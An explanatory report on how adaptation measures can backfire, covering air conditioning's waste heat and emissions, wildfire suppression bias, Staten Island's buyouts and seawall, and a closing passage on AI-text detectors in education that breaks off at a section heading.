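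San Francisco Bay has more time to agree on a plan, but no regional body can yet make its cities and counties follow one. The Bay Adapt initiative is trying to get them to agree. Its leader, Jessica Fain, welcomed estimates of damage in money because "everyone understands dollars", according to Scientific American's *Walling Off One Coastal Area Can Flood Another*. Hummel and colleagues suggest letting densely built areas pay landowners on low shores not to develop, so that those shores can flood. One model they give for raising money across the region is an existing tax of $12 a year on every property in the bay's nine counties, which pays for restoring the shoreline.

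## Air conditioning and fire suppression: defences that strengthen the hazard

Some defences make the hazard itself stronger, whereas the barriers around Bangkok moved floodwater without adding to it. An air conditioner cools a bedroom by heating the street outside, and putting out every small fire in a forest can make the next big one burn more fiercely. The stronger hazard then gives people a reason to use more of the defence, much as Bangladesh's sinking polders need ever higher embankments. How much this matters depends on how strong the feedback is and whether anyone can stop it without giving up the protection.

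### Lives saved by air conditioning

*Adapting to Climate Change* (Barreca, Clay and colleagues, 2016) matched monthly death records from US states with daily temperatures between 1900 and 2004. It found that days averaging above 80°F (27°C) became about 75% less deadly over the century, with almost all of the improvement after 1960. If hot days were still as dangerous as before 1960, about 20,000 more Americans would die each year.

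The researchers tested three possible explanations: electricity in the home, access to doctors and home air conditioning. Air conditioning accounted for essentially the whole decline, and the other two showed no clear effect. Air conditioners were not assigned at random, so something else that spread at the same time could be responsible. But air conditioning made no difference to deaths on cooler days, protected people over 65 more than younger people, and reduced deaths from heart and lung disease but not from car accidents. It is hard to think of another cause that would fit this pattern.

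A newer, lower estimate comes from a Yale study, which found that home air conditioning prevents over 5,260 deaths a year, more than halving the toll from heat (Peseckyte, 2026, *Air conditioners save thousands of lives every year in the US*). The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the older one uses the deadliness of heat before 1960 as its baseline. Even the lower figure adds up to nearly 58,000 lives saved between 2010 and 2020 (KLKN-TV, *Keeping cool saves thousands of lives yearly*).

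Only about 15% of the 3.5 billion people in hot climates owned an air conditioner in 2021, according to an estimate in the International Energy Agency's *Sustainable, Affordable Cooling Can Save Tens of Thousands of Lives Each Year*.

### Hotter streets

An air conditioner releases the heat it takes out of a building, plus the heat from the electricity it uses:

heat released = heat removed × (1 + 1/COP)

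An air conditioner's coefficient of performance (COP) is the units of heat it removes per unit of electricity. With a COP of 2.5, it uses 4 units of electricity to remove 10 units of heat from a room, and releases 14 units of heat outside. A machine twice as efficient would still release 12. Some of the room's heat would have leaked back out of the building anyway, but more slowly.

De Munck, Pigeon and colleagues (2012), in *How much can air conditioning increase air temperatures*, estimated the effect on Paris. They counted air conditioners in satellite and street-level photographs and obtained official records of large cooling towers. They simulated six days of the August 2003 heatwave on a grid of 250-metre squares, with different kinds and amounts of air conditioning. The table compares each case with a city without air conditioning.

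| Air conditioning in Paris | Heat released at full power | Approximate street warming |
|---|---|---|
| Existing mix of systems | 5.16 gigawatts | 0.5°C |
| Same heat, all released as hot air | 5.16 gigawatts | 1°C |
| Twice the heat, all released as hot air | 10.32 gigawatts | 2°C |
| Same cooling as in the row above, with no heat released to the air | None to the air | None |

The existing mix warms the streets less because it includes cooling towers that release 95% of their heat by evaporating water, which makes the air damper but not directly hotter. De Munck and colleagues expected owners to replace many of these towers with dry systems, because the towers need a lot of maintenance and can spread Legionnaires' disease.

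The streets warmed most at night, which makes it harder to sleep with the windows open. People use more air conditioning during the day, but the sun then stirs up a deep layer of air that dilutes the waste heat. The layer is much shallower at night. If the waste heat halves after dark while the layer shrinks to a fifth of its daytime depth, the air warms two and a half times as much as it would by day.

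The Paris figures may be too low. In a check of ten buildings, the photographic count had missed about half of the heat. The model also left out part of the feedback, because hotter streets did not make the simulated air conditioners work harder. However, no weather station stood close enough to a large source of waste heat to confirm the warming.

Phoenix, Arizona, provides better evidence that the effect is real. *Anthropogenic heating of the urban environment due to air conditioning* (2014) simulated ten days of extreme heat there and compared the results with readings from 11 weather stations. Including waste heat from air conditioning brought the simulated temperatures closer to the readings. This heat warmed some parts of the city by more than 1°C at night, but had a negligible effect near the ground by day. Francisco Salamanca, who led the study, told Climate Central that the extra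 heat increases demand for air conditioning. He suggested using the waste heat to heat water, and the researchers thought that reusing it could save Phoenix more than 1,200 megawatt-hours of electricity a day.

### Emissions and the climate

Air conditioners also warm the climate over decades, through emissions from power stations and leaks of refrigerants, the fluids that carry heat through the machine. IEA's *Cooling a hotter world* (2026) puts the electricity used to cool buildings at about 2,900 terawatt-hours a year, up 50% since 2015 and about 10% of the world's electricity use. Cooling makes up 30% of peak demand, so a heatwave can strain the grid when people most need cooling.

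The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates in *Global Cooling Watch 2025* that air conditioning and refrigeration emitted 4.1 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent in 2022. About two-thirds came from energy use and one-third from leaking refrigerants. UNEP expects the total to reach 7.2 billion tonnes by 2050 under present policies.

In *Rising Air-Conditioning Use Intensifies Global Warming*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues calculated that air conditioning adds about 0.05°C to global temperature by 2050 in their middle scenario. Only part of this is feedback, because most of the growth in air conditioning comes from people becoming rich enough to buy units they already needed. To isolate the feedback, the researchers ran the scenarios again with the need for cooling held at its 2010 level. Cooling made necessary by climate change accounted for only about 8% of the emissions in the middle scenario,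 and it added no more than 0.01°C in any scenario.

The climate feedback exists but is very weak. If 2°C of warming leads people to use enough extra air conditioning to add 0.01°C, that addition will cause only about 0.00005°C more, and each further addition will be smaller still. However, the estimate for air conditioning as a whole may be too low, because the IEA now expects cooling to use about 4,500 terawatt-hours by 2035, a level that Zhang and colleagues' middle scenario reaches only in 2050.

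As with Melbourne's desalination plant, air conditioning's emissions depend heavily on where the electricity comes from. In one of Zhang and colleagues' low-emission scenarios, air conditioners use 10% more energy in 2050 than in the middle scenario but produce 30% less greenhouse gas. Clean power doesn't reduce refrigerant leaks, which could make up as much as 60% of emissions from air conditioning by 2050. The Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to phase down the most common warming refrigerants, could avoid up to 0.4°C of warming by 2100, according to World Refrigeration Day's *Cooling Emissions and Policy Synthesis Report*. But Zhang and colleagues find that the switch to less harmful refrigerants is slow.

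UNEP calculates that better buildings, more fans, efficient machines and a faster refrigerant phase-down could cut cooling emissions in 2050 from 7.2 to 2.6 billion tonnes. Clean electricity could bring them down to 0.2 billion tonnes, 97% below the 7.2 billion. That would nearly eliminate the climate feedback, but air conditioners would still release hot air into the street, even if they ran on solar power and used harmless refrigerants.

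Reducing the heat that machines have to remove helps with both problems. Shutters and insulation keep heat out. According to the IEA, an air conditioner set at 26°C with a fan can feel as comfortable as one set at 24°C without a fan, while using about 25% less energy.

### The argument in France

France, Germany and the UK had record heat in June 2026. *Eight facts about air conditioning amid an overheated global debate* (Chandrasekhar, Gabbatiss and colleagues, 2026) describes air conditioning as a new front in the international "culture war" over climate policy. Nearly 90% of American households have an air conditioner. Pielke, who writes the newsletter The Honest Broker, puts the share at 25% in France, 5% in the UK and 3% in Germany.

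Heat deaths are an argument for more air conditioning. EconoFact's *Fact Check* (2026) cites an estimate that heat killed an average of 60,000 Europeans a year from 2022 to 2024. The usual objections to air conditioning are waste heat and emissions. The emissions argument is unusually weak in France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, but the waste heat argument is fairly strong in a city as dense as Paris. Euronews (2023) reports a simulation in which widespread air conditioning warmed Paris by up to 2.4°C after nine days of a heatwave like the one in 2003, which killed more than 14,000 people in France.

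A rough calculation shows when the waste heat would cancel the benefit. EconoFact cites a study in which people with air conditioning were about a quarter as likely as others to die from heat. Suppose that is entirely due to the machines, though owners may also be richer and healthier. If a random 25% of people have air conditioning, and hotter streets multiply everyone else's risk by k, deaths compared with a city that has no air conditioning are

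0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × k

This equals 1 when k is 1.25, so air conditioning would save no lives overall if its waste heat raised other people's risk by 25%. One or two extra degrees at night might plausibly raise risk that much in a severe heatwave.

The result changes if air conditioners go to the people most at risk. Pielke estimates that people over 65 account for about 93% of Europe's heat deaths, and suggests equipping care homes, hospital wards and older people's homes first. If everyone over 65 had air conditioning and nobody else did, the sum would be 0.93 × 0.25 + 0.07 × k, and other people's risk would have to rise about elevenfold to cancel the benefit. People over 65 are about a fifth of the population, so this would also need far fewer machines than cooling every home.

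Paris can also send the heat somewhere other than the street. In UNEP's *Amid rising heat, sustainable cooling can slash emissions* (2025), the city's mayor, Anne Hidalgo, said Paris was developing Europe's largest district cooling network. Such a network pipes cold water to many buildings from a few central plants, and some of the plants in Paris release their heat into the Seine.

De Munck and colleagues found that the existing plants did not warm the river enough to affect the air above it. In their scenario for a future network, they assumed that none of the heat reached the air. That assumption is too optimistic for a network serving the whole city. Even a river carrying 500 cubic metres of water per second would warm by about 5°C if it absorbed all 10.32 gigawatts. The Seine can probably absorb the heat from hospitals and large offices, but other buildings will need different solutions.

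Planting trees, insulating buildings and making roofs more reflective would also help. *Heatwaves in Paris. Can we cope without air conditioning?*, from the French national research agency CNRS, describes a simulation that combined these measures with moderate use of air conditioning. Simulated nights were up to 4.2°C cooler than with air conditioning alone. But newly planted trees take years to give much shade, while an air conditioner works the day someone installs it.

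### How putting out fires makes the remaining fires worse

Small fires burn up dead wood and undergrowth. If crews put them out, this fuel builds up each year, so a later fire burns hotter and is harder to stop. Foresters have known about this for decades and call it the fire suppression paradox.

*Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change* (Kreider, Higuera and colleagues, 2024) describes another effect, the suppression bias. Crews can usually put out a mild fire but can do little about an extreme one, so the fires that escape are mostly extreme. In the United States, firefighters contain 97–99% of fires before they reach 121 hectares (300 acres). Civil Beat's *Most wildfires are put out quickly but that's causing more severe fires* (2024) reports that the 2% that escape account for about 98% of the area burned in a typical year.

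The bias can appear in the first year of suppression, before any extra fuel builds up. In a hypothetical forest with 90 mild fires and 10 extreme ones, each mild fire burns 100 hectares, 10% of it severely, and each extreme fire burns 1,000 hectares, 60% of it severely. Without firefighters, 19,000 hectares burn, 36% of them severely. If crews stop every mild fire but none of the extreme ones, 10,000 hectares burn, 60% of them severely.

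In this example, the area burned severely fell from 6,900 hectares to 6,000. The suppression bias makes the average fire more severe, but it doesn't by itself increase the area that burns severely. The forest loses the mild fires, which many plants and animals depend on, and people see only the frightening ones.

### Five million simulated fires

Researchers can't easily measure the bias in real forests because people fight at least some fires almost everywhere, so Kreider and colleagues used a computer model. Each fire started on a random day of a 150-day season, with its own wind and moisture. They simulated each fire under five responses: none, three levels of conventional firefighting, and a "progressive" approach in which crews let mild fires spread but work harder against more intense ones. At the "maximum" level of conventional firefighting, crews reached the fire within an hour.

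They repeated this for increasingly dry forests, covering 240 years of climate change at a high-emission pace, and separately for forests with increasing amounts of fuel. Each series had five million simulated fires. No fire affected the fuel left for later ones, so any difference between the responses had to come from the bias and not the paradox.

Compared with no suppression, maximum suppression more than doubled the average share of a fire that burned severely. It raised average severity as much as 102 years of climate change would. The progressive approach cut the severely burned share by about 17% compared with no suppression. The table shows how many years the annual burned area took to double.

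| Response | Doubling time as the climate dries | Doubling time as fuel builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum suppression | 14 years | 19 years |
| No suppression | 39 years | 94 years |
| Progressive suppression | 44 years | 133 years |

Burned area can grow faster under maximum suppression even though less land burns in total. Suppose that 10,000 hectares would burn each year without firefighters, and crews prevent 90% of that, so 1,000 burn. Later, in a drier climate, 20,000 hectares would burn without them, and they can prevent only half, so 10,000 burn. The area burned has risen tenfold with firefighters and would only have doubled without them, but they still keep 10,000 hectares a year from burning. The danger is that people will have built homes and set budgets expecting only 1,000 hectares to burn each year, much as people do behind a levee.

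Under maximum suppression, a few large fires burned most of the area in the model, as happens in real landscapes. The largest 1% of fires burned 91% of the total area, compared with 98% in long-term US records. With no suppression, they burned only 4%. Kreider and colleagues also point to protected areas, where crews tend to put out fewer fires and the fires tend to be less severe. But the simulated landscape has uniform fuel and no gaps, so an unsuppressed fire never runs into land that burned recently. The model also contains no houses and doesn't count deaths, so it can't show whether a town is better off with less firefighting.

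Suppression does better in other models. *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, a simulation of Mediterranean landscapes, found that strong active suppression could reduce the area burned by up to about 89%, and that climate change made little difference to this. Without firefighting, climate change increased the area burned by up to 64%. If crews can stop most fires in bad weather as well as good, the suppression bias will be small. Kreider and colleagues assume that they can't, and the US record of a few enormous fires supports that assumption.

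### Why agencies keep putting fires out

Managers can reduce both problems by letting some wildfires burn in mild weather, or by lighting prescribed burns, which are fires planned to consume fuel under chosen conditions. Kreider and colleagues suggest continuing to put out fires near buildings and letting more fires burn elsewhere. But they say that the culture and policies of many land agencies still favour suppression, and that much of the public expects crews to put out every fire.

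A manager's incentives are lopsided. Suppose a prescribed burn has a 0.5% chance of escaping and doing $100 million of damage, an expected loss of $500,000. Suppose also that a wildfire has a 10% chance of reaching the same area over the next decade, and that the burn would reduce the wildfire's damage from $100 million to $60 million. The burn's expected saving is $4 million, eight times its expected loss. But a manager who carries out 100 such burns has about a 39% chance of at least one escape.

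Responsibility is easier to trace for a planned burn that escapes than for a wildfire that destroys a town because nobody had burned the fuel. Everyone knows who lit the burn and when, but the wildfire results from lightning, drought and decades of decisions by people who have since retired. No single decision to put out a small fire looks like a mistake, and each may have saved a barn. The benefit of a successful burn is also invisible, because nobody can identify the houses it saved.

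It is reasonable to hold an agency responsible for fires it lights, since the neighbours didn't choose the risk and the threat of blame encourages care. But the agency faces no similar pressure over the fuel it leaves unburned. It could publish the expected damage from postponing each burn beside that from carrying it out, so that somebody would have to defend waiting too. Smoke is another obstacle, because more mild fires would mean more days of light smoke for people nearby, even if they reduced the heavy smoke from big fires. Kreider and colleagues recommend subsidizing air filters and opening public rooms with clean air.

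The suppression bias also makes suppression politically harder to change. People who have seen only extreme fires are less likely to support letting a mild one burn, so crews put out more mild fires, and the next generation also sees only extreme ones.

### Which feedbacks better technology can remove

Clean power and new refrigerants can remove nearly all of the emissions from air conditioning without reducing cooling, so the feedback from emissions is a reason to change the equipment rather than ration its use. Waste heat is unavoidable, because an air conditioner works by moving heat out of the building. More efficient machines can reduce the extra heat that comes from the electricity they use, and the rest can be piped to a river instead of released into the street.

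In principle, the built-up fuel can be removed. Crews could keep putting out wildfires if someone also burned or cleared enough undergrowth, but the burning or clearing would have to be repeated for as long as the forest kept growing.

Any firefighting that works better on mild fires than on extreme ones produces the suppression bias. Faster detection and more aircraft could strengthen it if they help crews catch the last few mild fires but not the extreme ones, because the fires that escape would then be worse on average. Managers can weaken the bias only by letting some mild fires burn, and every new house in the forest reduces the area where they can safely do that.

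## Staten Island after Hurricane Sandy: buyouts beside a planned seawall

Levees and fire crews become harder to withdraw as more people build homes that depend on them. Managed retreat, the planned movement of people and buildings out of a hazardous place, removes those homes. In the United States this usually happens through buyouts, in which a government buys a flood-prone house from a willing owner, demolishes it and keeps the land as open space.

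Hurricane Sandy hit Staten Island, a borough of New York City, on 29 October 2012 and killed 23 people there. New York chose buyouts for a small part of one of the island's shores and a seawall for most of it. The state bought several hundred homes over the next few years. In 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers was still designing the main seawall.

### The buyout at Oakwood Beach

Oakwood Beach, one of several neighbourhoods built on wetlands along the island's east shore, had flooded repeatedly before Sandy. After the storm, residents formed a committee and asked the state to buy their homes. By February 2013, 141 owners in an area of about 200 homes had asked for buyouts, according to Claims Journal's *Staten Island Area Hit by Sandy Chosen for Buyouts* (2013). WNYC's *A Sandy-Devastated Neighborhood Returns to Nature* (2016) reported interest from 300 of 320 homes.

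The state offered the full pre-storm value of each home. It added 5% for owners who stayed nearby and 10% in the most flood-prone areas, so an owner who qualified for both could get $460,000 for a $400,000 home. According to a case study, *Foxbeach, Staten Island, New York*, the state at first planned to pay the 10% only if a whole block agreed to leave. That would have discouraged holdouts, but a single refusal would have cost every neighbour the bonus, which was $40,000 on a $400,000 home. The state dropped the condition because it worried about dividing neighbours and making the sales less than voluntary.

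Some of the prices look high. DNAinfo (2014), a local news site, reported that the state paid $465,000 for a one-storey house of 512 square feet. The city's finance department had put its pre-Sandy market value at $202,000. Even if the price included the full 15% in bonuses, the state must have valued the house at about $404,000, twice the city's figure. The city's estimate may have been far too low, or the state may have been generous.

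At one stage the New York State Senate recorded 496 buyout applications, 394 offers and 276 completed sales on Staten Island. The sales cost $112.3 million, about $407,000 each. The state eventually bought more than 500 homes there for about $200 million. Some owners wanted to sell but couldn't because they had problems with their deeds or faced foreclosure.

The state was completing purchases by the end of October 2013, a year after the storm, which is very fast for a buyout. Residents' early organizing helped, as did funding from the federal housing department instead of FEMA, whose buyouts usually take much longer.

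Organizing also affected which places got an offer. According to the New York State Senate's *Governor Cuomo and Senator Lanza announce state buyout*, the state considered past storm damage, shared interest among owners of adjoining properties, and agreement among local officials. Buying homes in clusters makes sense because a large empty area can store more water and no longer needs roads and sewers, but these criteria favour neighbourhoods where somebody can run a campaign.

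In December 2013, 132 owners in nearby South Beach also asked for buyouts, and Joe McAllister, the head of their civic association, wanted some of the land returned to nature (Claims Journal, 2013). WNYC's *Cuomo Limits Sandy Buyout Program to Three City Nabes* reported that the state had limited the "wildly popular" programme to three neighbourhoods in the city. South Beach was not offered buyouts. City Limits describes the buyouts as an exception to the city's general policy of defending its shore. South Beach was left relying on the planned seawall, and by October 2024 McAllister was appearing in an article for the Army Corps, *Seawall will raise quality of life for shore communities* (Castagna, 2024).

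### The seawall's rising cost and long delays

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *South Shore Staten Island, Fort Wadsworth to Oakwood Beach* (2024) describes a plan for about 5.3 miles of seawall, flood wall and levee that would reduce the flood risk to more than 30,000 people and 7,300 buildings.

The project's 2019 agreement put its cost at $615 million. By February 2024 the estimate was $2.09 billion, and Engineering News-Record's *Army Corps Terminates Key NY Surge Barrier Contract* gave it as $2.3 billion in July 2026, almost four times the 2019 figure. Part of the increase pays for design improvements. Newer modelling showed that too much water would wash over the seawall as originally designed, so engineers raised it by two feet and replaced buried rock with a double row of sheet piles.

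The Corps first expected to finish in 2021, then in 2026, according to NY1's *Staten Island seawall delayed due to radiation cleanup* (2021). In March 2026 it was still designing the seawall but had begun building a drainage area at South Beach, according to Staten Islander's *Amidst uncertainties in federal funding for various state local projects* (2026). In June it ended Triumph Construction's $133 million contract for the drainage work, accusing the company of slow progress and safety lapses, including an overturned drill rig. Triumph's lawyer blamed the Corps for managing the project poorly and was preparing legal action.

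At the southern end, the Corps can't build the levee until somebody cleans up radioactive waste in Great Kills Park, a former landfill. A police flight detected the radiation in 2005. In 2026 the National Park Service still could not say when the clean-up would begin, according to Staten Island Advance's *‘Top priority’: Officials demand action on Staten Island radiation cleanup* (2026). The Corps expects to have all seven contracts under way by about 2030, so the project will finish at least 18 years after Sandy.

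The Corps estimates that the wall would prevent an average of $89 million of damage a year over 50 years. At that rate, a nine-year delay after 2021 would allow about $800 million in expected damage, or somewhat less because the sea is lower now than it will be later. The delay also lets the government keep its money for longer, which offsets much of this loss in a benefit-cost calculation but leaves residents without a wall in the meantime.

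Once built, the seawall should hold back a flood with a 0.3% chance of occurring in 2032. By 2082, sea level rise would increase the annual chance of a flood beyond its design to 0.6%. If the risk grows steadily, the chance of at least one such flood over those 50 years is about 20%. The Corps designed the foundations to carry another three feet of wall, an example of the staged planning used on the Thames, but it would need new authorization to add the height.

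The ratio of benefits to costs is only 1.1 to 1. The estimated cost has since risen by about 10%, which would eliminate most of that margin unless the value of the benefits has risen too.

The Corps also warns that the wall will not reduce the risk of deaths in major storms, and that people must still evacuate. As a condition of the project, local authorities must tell residents at least once a year how much protection they have, and must use zoning and other rules to prevent "unwise future development". These are sensible precautions against the levee effect, but they depend on local governments that benefit from new building.

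### How a buyout works and why it is slow

Most American buyouts use FEMA money and go roughly like this:

1. The president declares a major disaster, which can release grant money to the state.
2. A local government finds owners who are willing to sell.
3. It applies to FEMA through the state, after comparing benefits with costs and reviewing the effects on the environment and historic buildings.
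4. FEMA approves the project and typically pays 75% of its cost.
5. The local government offers each owner the home's value before the disaster. FEMA lets owners withdraw.
6. After the sale, the local government demolishes the house and keeps the land open permanently.

Cackley told Congress in 2026 that states took an average of 16 months after a disaster just to submit their applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Floodplain Buyouts* puts the average time to commit money from FEMA's main programme at 19.5 months. The whole process typically takes at least two to three years, and small towns often have no staff who know how to manage it.

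Owners need somewhere to live while they wait for a buyout. If a house has a 10% chance of flooding each year, the chance of another flood is 19% over a two-year wait and 41% over a five-year wait. Owners must also decide whether to repair the house. If they do, they may spend their savings on a building that the government will demolish, or decide to stay after putting in so much work.

The cost share can also prevent a sale. Some towns can't afford their 25% share and pass it on to the owners. An owner with a $300,000 house would then receive $225,000, which is not enough to pay off a $250,000 mortgage. The town also loses the property tax on every house it clears.

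Cackley's agency, GAO, has suggested approving certain houses for buyouts before a flood. FEMA could then make an offer while the owner is still deciding whether to rebuild. GAO expects this to speed up buyouts, but not to help with the cost share or the shortage of local staff.

### Federal money in 2025 and 2026

Buyouts slowed further in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Funding for FEMA Hazard Mitigation Assistance in 2025* found that only three disasters had received new money from FEMA's main buyout programme after 20 January 2025. FEMA could provide up to $81.8 million for them, but by 15 January 2026 it had committed $740,185, less than 1% of that, all for management costs.

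FEMA announced in April 2025 that it was ending a second programme, which can pay for projects before a disaster happens, but in December a court ordered it to reverse the decision. Sommer (2026), in *Communities are waiting on billions in disaster funding from the Trump administration*, reported in April 2026 that a backlog at FEMA was still holding up projects in hundreds of communities.

Hurricane Helene struck North Carolina in September 2024, but the first buyout approvals did not come until January 2026, according to WFAE (2026), a public radio station in Charlotte. By February FEMA had approved 82 purchases, and more than 575 applications were still waiting. Public Radio East reported in *FEMA approves severely stalled home buyouts for Helene survivors despite funding freeze* (2026) that FEMA released another $26 million for 75 homes in April. Many of these owners had waited a year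 and a half, about six months longer than the first sellers in Oakwood Beach.

### Who sells, and where they go

Between 1989 and 2025, FEMA grants protected 95,762 individual flood-prone properties, 69,415 of them (about 72.5%) through buyouts and another 23% by raising the building. These figures leave out levees and seawalls, so they don't show that the United States mostly responds to floods by retreating. FEMA has averaged fewer than 1,900 buyouts a year. At that pace, it would take about 120 years to buy all 227,000 unprotected properties that have flooded repeatedly, even if no more were added.

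In *Managed retreat through voluntary buyouts of flood-prone properties*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) analysed 43,633 FEMA buyouts between 1989 and 2017. Half of the projects bought three properties or fewer, and the average size fell from 19 properties in the first decade to 7 in the last. Projects took an average of 5.7 years from the disaster until FEMA closed the grant, although owners usually sold before that.

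Small buyout projects can leave what officials call a checkerboard, with occupied houses scattered among empty plots. The town must still maintain roads and collect rubbish for the people who remain, and it can't turn the land into a large marsh. Oakwood Beach mostly avoided this because nearly all its owners wanted to leave. Forcing the last few owners to sell would solve the problem, but several officials and others told GAO that compulsory purchases could face strong opposition.

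Mach and colleagues found that counties with buyouts were richer and more densely populated than those without, probably because richer counties have more staff and money to handle the applications. Within the counties that had buyouts, however, the buyouts were in poorer, less dense and more racially diverse areas. Florida, Louisiana and Mississippi had the most flood damage but ranked only 23rd, 18th and 21st among the states for buyouts.

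Rice University's *Flood buyouts benefit cities and their whitest at-risk neighborhoods* describes a study by the sociologist James Elliott and colleagues, which found that buyouts disproportionately went to at-risk homes in the whitest communities of the largest cities. That finding doesn't necessarily contradict Mach and colleagues, who compared buyout areas with all other areas in the same county, including ones with little flood risk.

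Elliott and Wang, in *Managed Retreat*, traced 9,551 homeowners to their new addresses. About 70% reduced their flood risk and 8% increased it, and the average risk fell from 5.6 to 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 10. The median move was 7.4 miles by road, and 74% of owners stayed within 20 miles, so they could often keep the same jobs and friends.

Among people who moved less than 20 miles from a mostly white neighbourhood, 96% went to another one. In metropolitan areas the share was 95%, compared with the 77% expected if they had picked a nearby neighbourhood at random. Owners in mostly white areas also tended to stay until their flood risk was higher. Related research by Elliott and two colleagues found that relocation was more disruptive for people from neighbourhoods that were not white or affluent, according to PreventionWeb's *Flood relocation programs more disruptive*.

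### When a buyout disappoints

Many people leave floodplains without any help, so counting the families who moved to safety overstates what buyouts achieve. Young (2026), in *Does government-assisted relocation help households*, compared almost 15,000 buyout participants with neighbours in the same postal area and on the same mapped floodplain. Five years after approval, participants were 20 percentage points more likely to have moved. Shortly after approval, they were about 13 points more likely to live outside the mapped floodplain, but this gap narrowed to about 5 points after 15 years as neighbours gradually left too.

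The participants' finances did not suffer overall. After three years, their credit card debt was about $1,700 lower than their neighbours', and their credit scores showed no lasting effect. However, people whose homes had flooded badly were probably more likely both to accept a buyout and to leave without one, and Young's comparison can't fully correct for this.

A buyout raised the chance of moving by only about 6 percentage points in mostly Black neighbourhoods, compared with 18 points in areas where fewer than 20% of residents were Black. The average payment was $40,583 in areas with a large Black population and $93,977 in areas with a large white population. Paying market value can disadvantage residents of areas with low house prices, because $40,000 rarely buys a comparable house on safer ground. Someone who takes the money may end up without a mortgage or a home of their own.

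Young also compared the benefits with the costs over 30 years. Counting every participant's move as a result of the programme, Young found $1.28 in benefits for each dollar spent. Counting only the additional people who left the floodplain because of the programme, Young found $0.84. Under the second method, the benefits exceeded the costs in only about 10% of simulations, and a buyout would break even only if the house had roughly a 24% chance of a damaging flood each year.

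The lower figure is probably too low when the government demolishes the house. If a family leaves without a buyout, another family usually moves in, and the house can flood again. Young also leaves out benefits to health, wetlands and neighbouring homes. Mach and colleagues, by contrast, cite analyses of individual properties in which the benefits far exceeded the costs. Buyouts are therefore likely to be worthwhile for houses that flood every few years, but the case for them is weaker for houses that flood rarely. Cheap federal insurance also gives owners of the riskiest houses less reason to sell.

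### Buying or protecting

The table compares the two policies on Staten Island.

| | Buyouts | Seawall |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $200 million for more than 500 homes | About $2.3 billion for 7,300 buildings |
| Time | Sales under way within a year | Main wall still in design after 13 years |
| Who decides | Individual owners, in areas the state selects | Congress, the Corps, the state and the city |
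| What people lose | Their homes and neighbourhood | Some land for the wall and drainage |
| Remaining risk | None on the cleared land | About 19% of expected damage |
| Can it be reversed? | The land stays open, but could hold flood defences later | Engineers can raise the wall, but removing it would expose thousands of people |

At $407,000 a building, buying all 7,300 would have cost about $3 billion, more than the wall. If there had been half as many buildings, buying them all would have cost about $1.5 billion, while the wall would have cost much the same. The two costs would be equal at about 5,650 buildings, or roughly 1,060 for each mile of wall. This is a rough estimate because property prices have risen since the buyouts, some of the 7,300 buildings are businesses, and abandoning the whole shore would also mean replacing schools, a hospital and a railway.

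The same logic applies worldwide. Lincke and Hinkel (2018), in *Protect or retreat?*, modelled which coasts would be worth protecting this century under many assumptions about sea level, economic growth and discount rates. If people could not move away, coasts with 90% of the world's coastal population would be worth protecting in every scenario. With migration, the share fell to 75%. Global Climate Forum's *Coastal protection can significantly reduce migration from sea-level rise* describes later work by the same researchers, which found that protection made economic sense on only about 3% of the world's coastline. That 3% has about 78% of the people living on coastal floodplains and 92% of the property.

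Protection therefore pays best in dense cities, and retreat is usually cheaper on thinly populated coasts. In the later model, between 17 and 72 million people would have to leave unprotected coasts by 2100. But as with Bangkok's barriers, measuring costs in money favours places with expensive property. Going by American buyouts, the rural and poorer places where people retreat in the model are also the least likely to get government help with moving. People there may have to leave without that help, or stay because they can't afford to go.

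A city can also combine buyouts with a seawall. A seawall can trap rain on the landward side, as the walls in Fiji did, so the Corps' plan for Staten Island includes ponds and preserved open space behind the wall. The plan needs permanent legal restrictions to keep people from living on some of that land. Buying homes on the lowest ground first can provide some of the space and leaves fewer people at risk until the wall is built.

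## AI-text detectors in education: false confidence and wrongly accused students

Climate policy separates mitigation, which cuts the emissions that cause warming, from adaptation, such as the seawall and buyouts on Staten Island. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide AI policy in a similar way. Their equivalent of mitigation is controlling what AI systems can do and who can get them, while adaptation means reducing the harm that a given AI capability does once it has spread. They expect society to need more adaptation as AI gets cheaper to build, because controls at the source would have to cover more and more developers.

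Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away secrets. Avoidance makes the attempt harder, for example by keeping staff contact details private. Defence makes it less likely to succeed, perhaps with a tool that warns staff about suspicious messages. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, and here they suggest keeping some false documents among the real ones. They also want governments to encourage defensive AI, which detects, blocks or repairs harm, and recommend checking whether each measure works before expanding it.

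The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes efforts to make society more resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested". It calls algorithms for detecting AI-generated content "nascent", and warns that governments can entrench ineffective measures by acting too early.

Universities had already bought such detectors by then. Turnitin, whose plagiarism-checking software many of them used, added an AI detector in 2023. Chatbots could now write a student's essay in seconds, and the detector gave teachers a percentage that seemed to show which students had used one.

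### How detectors score an essay

Some detectors measure how predictable the writing is. A language model reads the essay and estimates, at each point, how likely the next word was. The detector combines these estimates into a number called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities the model assigned to the n words the writer chose. If it assigned every word a 1-in-20 chance, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to produce likely words, so low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. According to the research organization Epoch AI, the commercial detector GPTZero uses perplexity and "burstiness", or how much the predictability varies through the text. Two of its competitors, Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing to detect whatever differences help separate the two.

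A detector usually produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an essay counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more AI text through. If a careful student's own essay scores 0.60 and a chatbot's scores 0.55, any threshold low enough to flag the chatbot's essay will also flag the student's.

Choosing which labels to act on has the same effect as moving the threshold. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on real admissions essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both tools very rarely labelled these essays "AI", but also counting "mixed" labels and low-confidence results raised GPTZero's error rate about tenfold.

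### From 61% to almost zero

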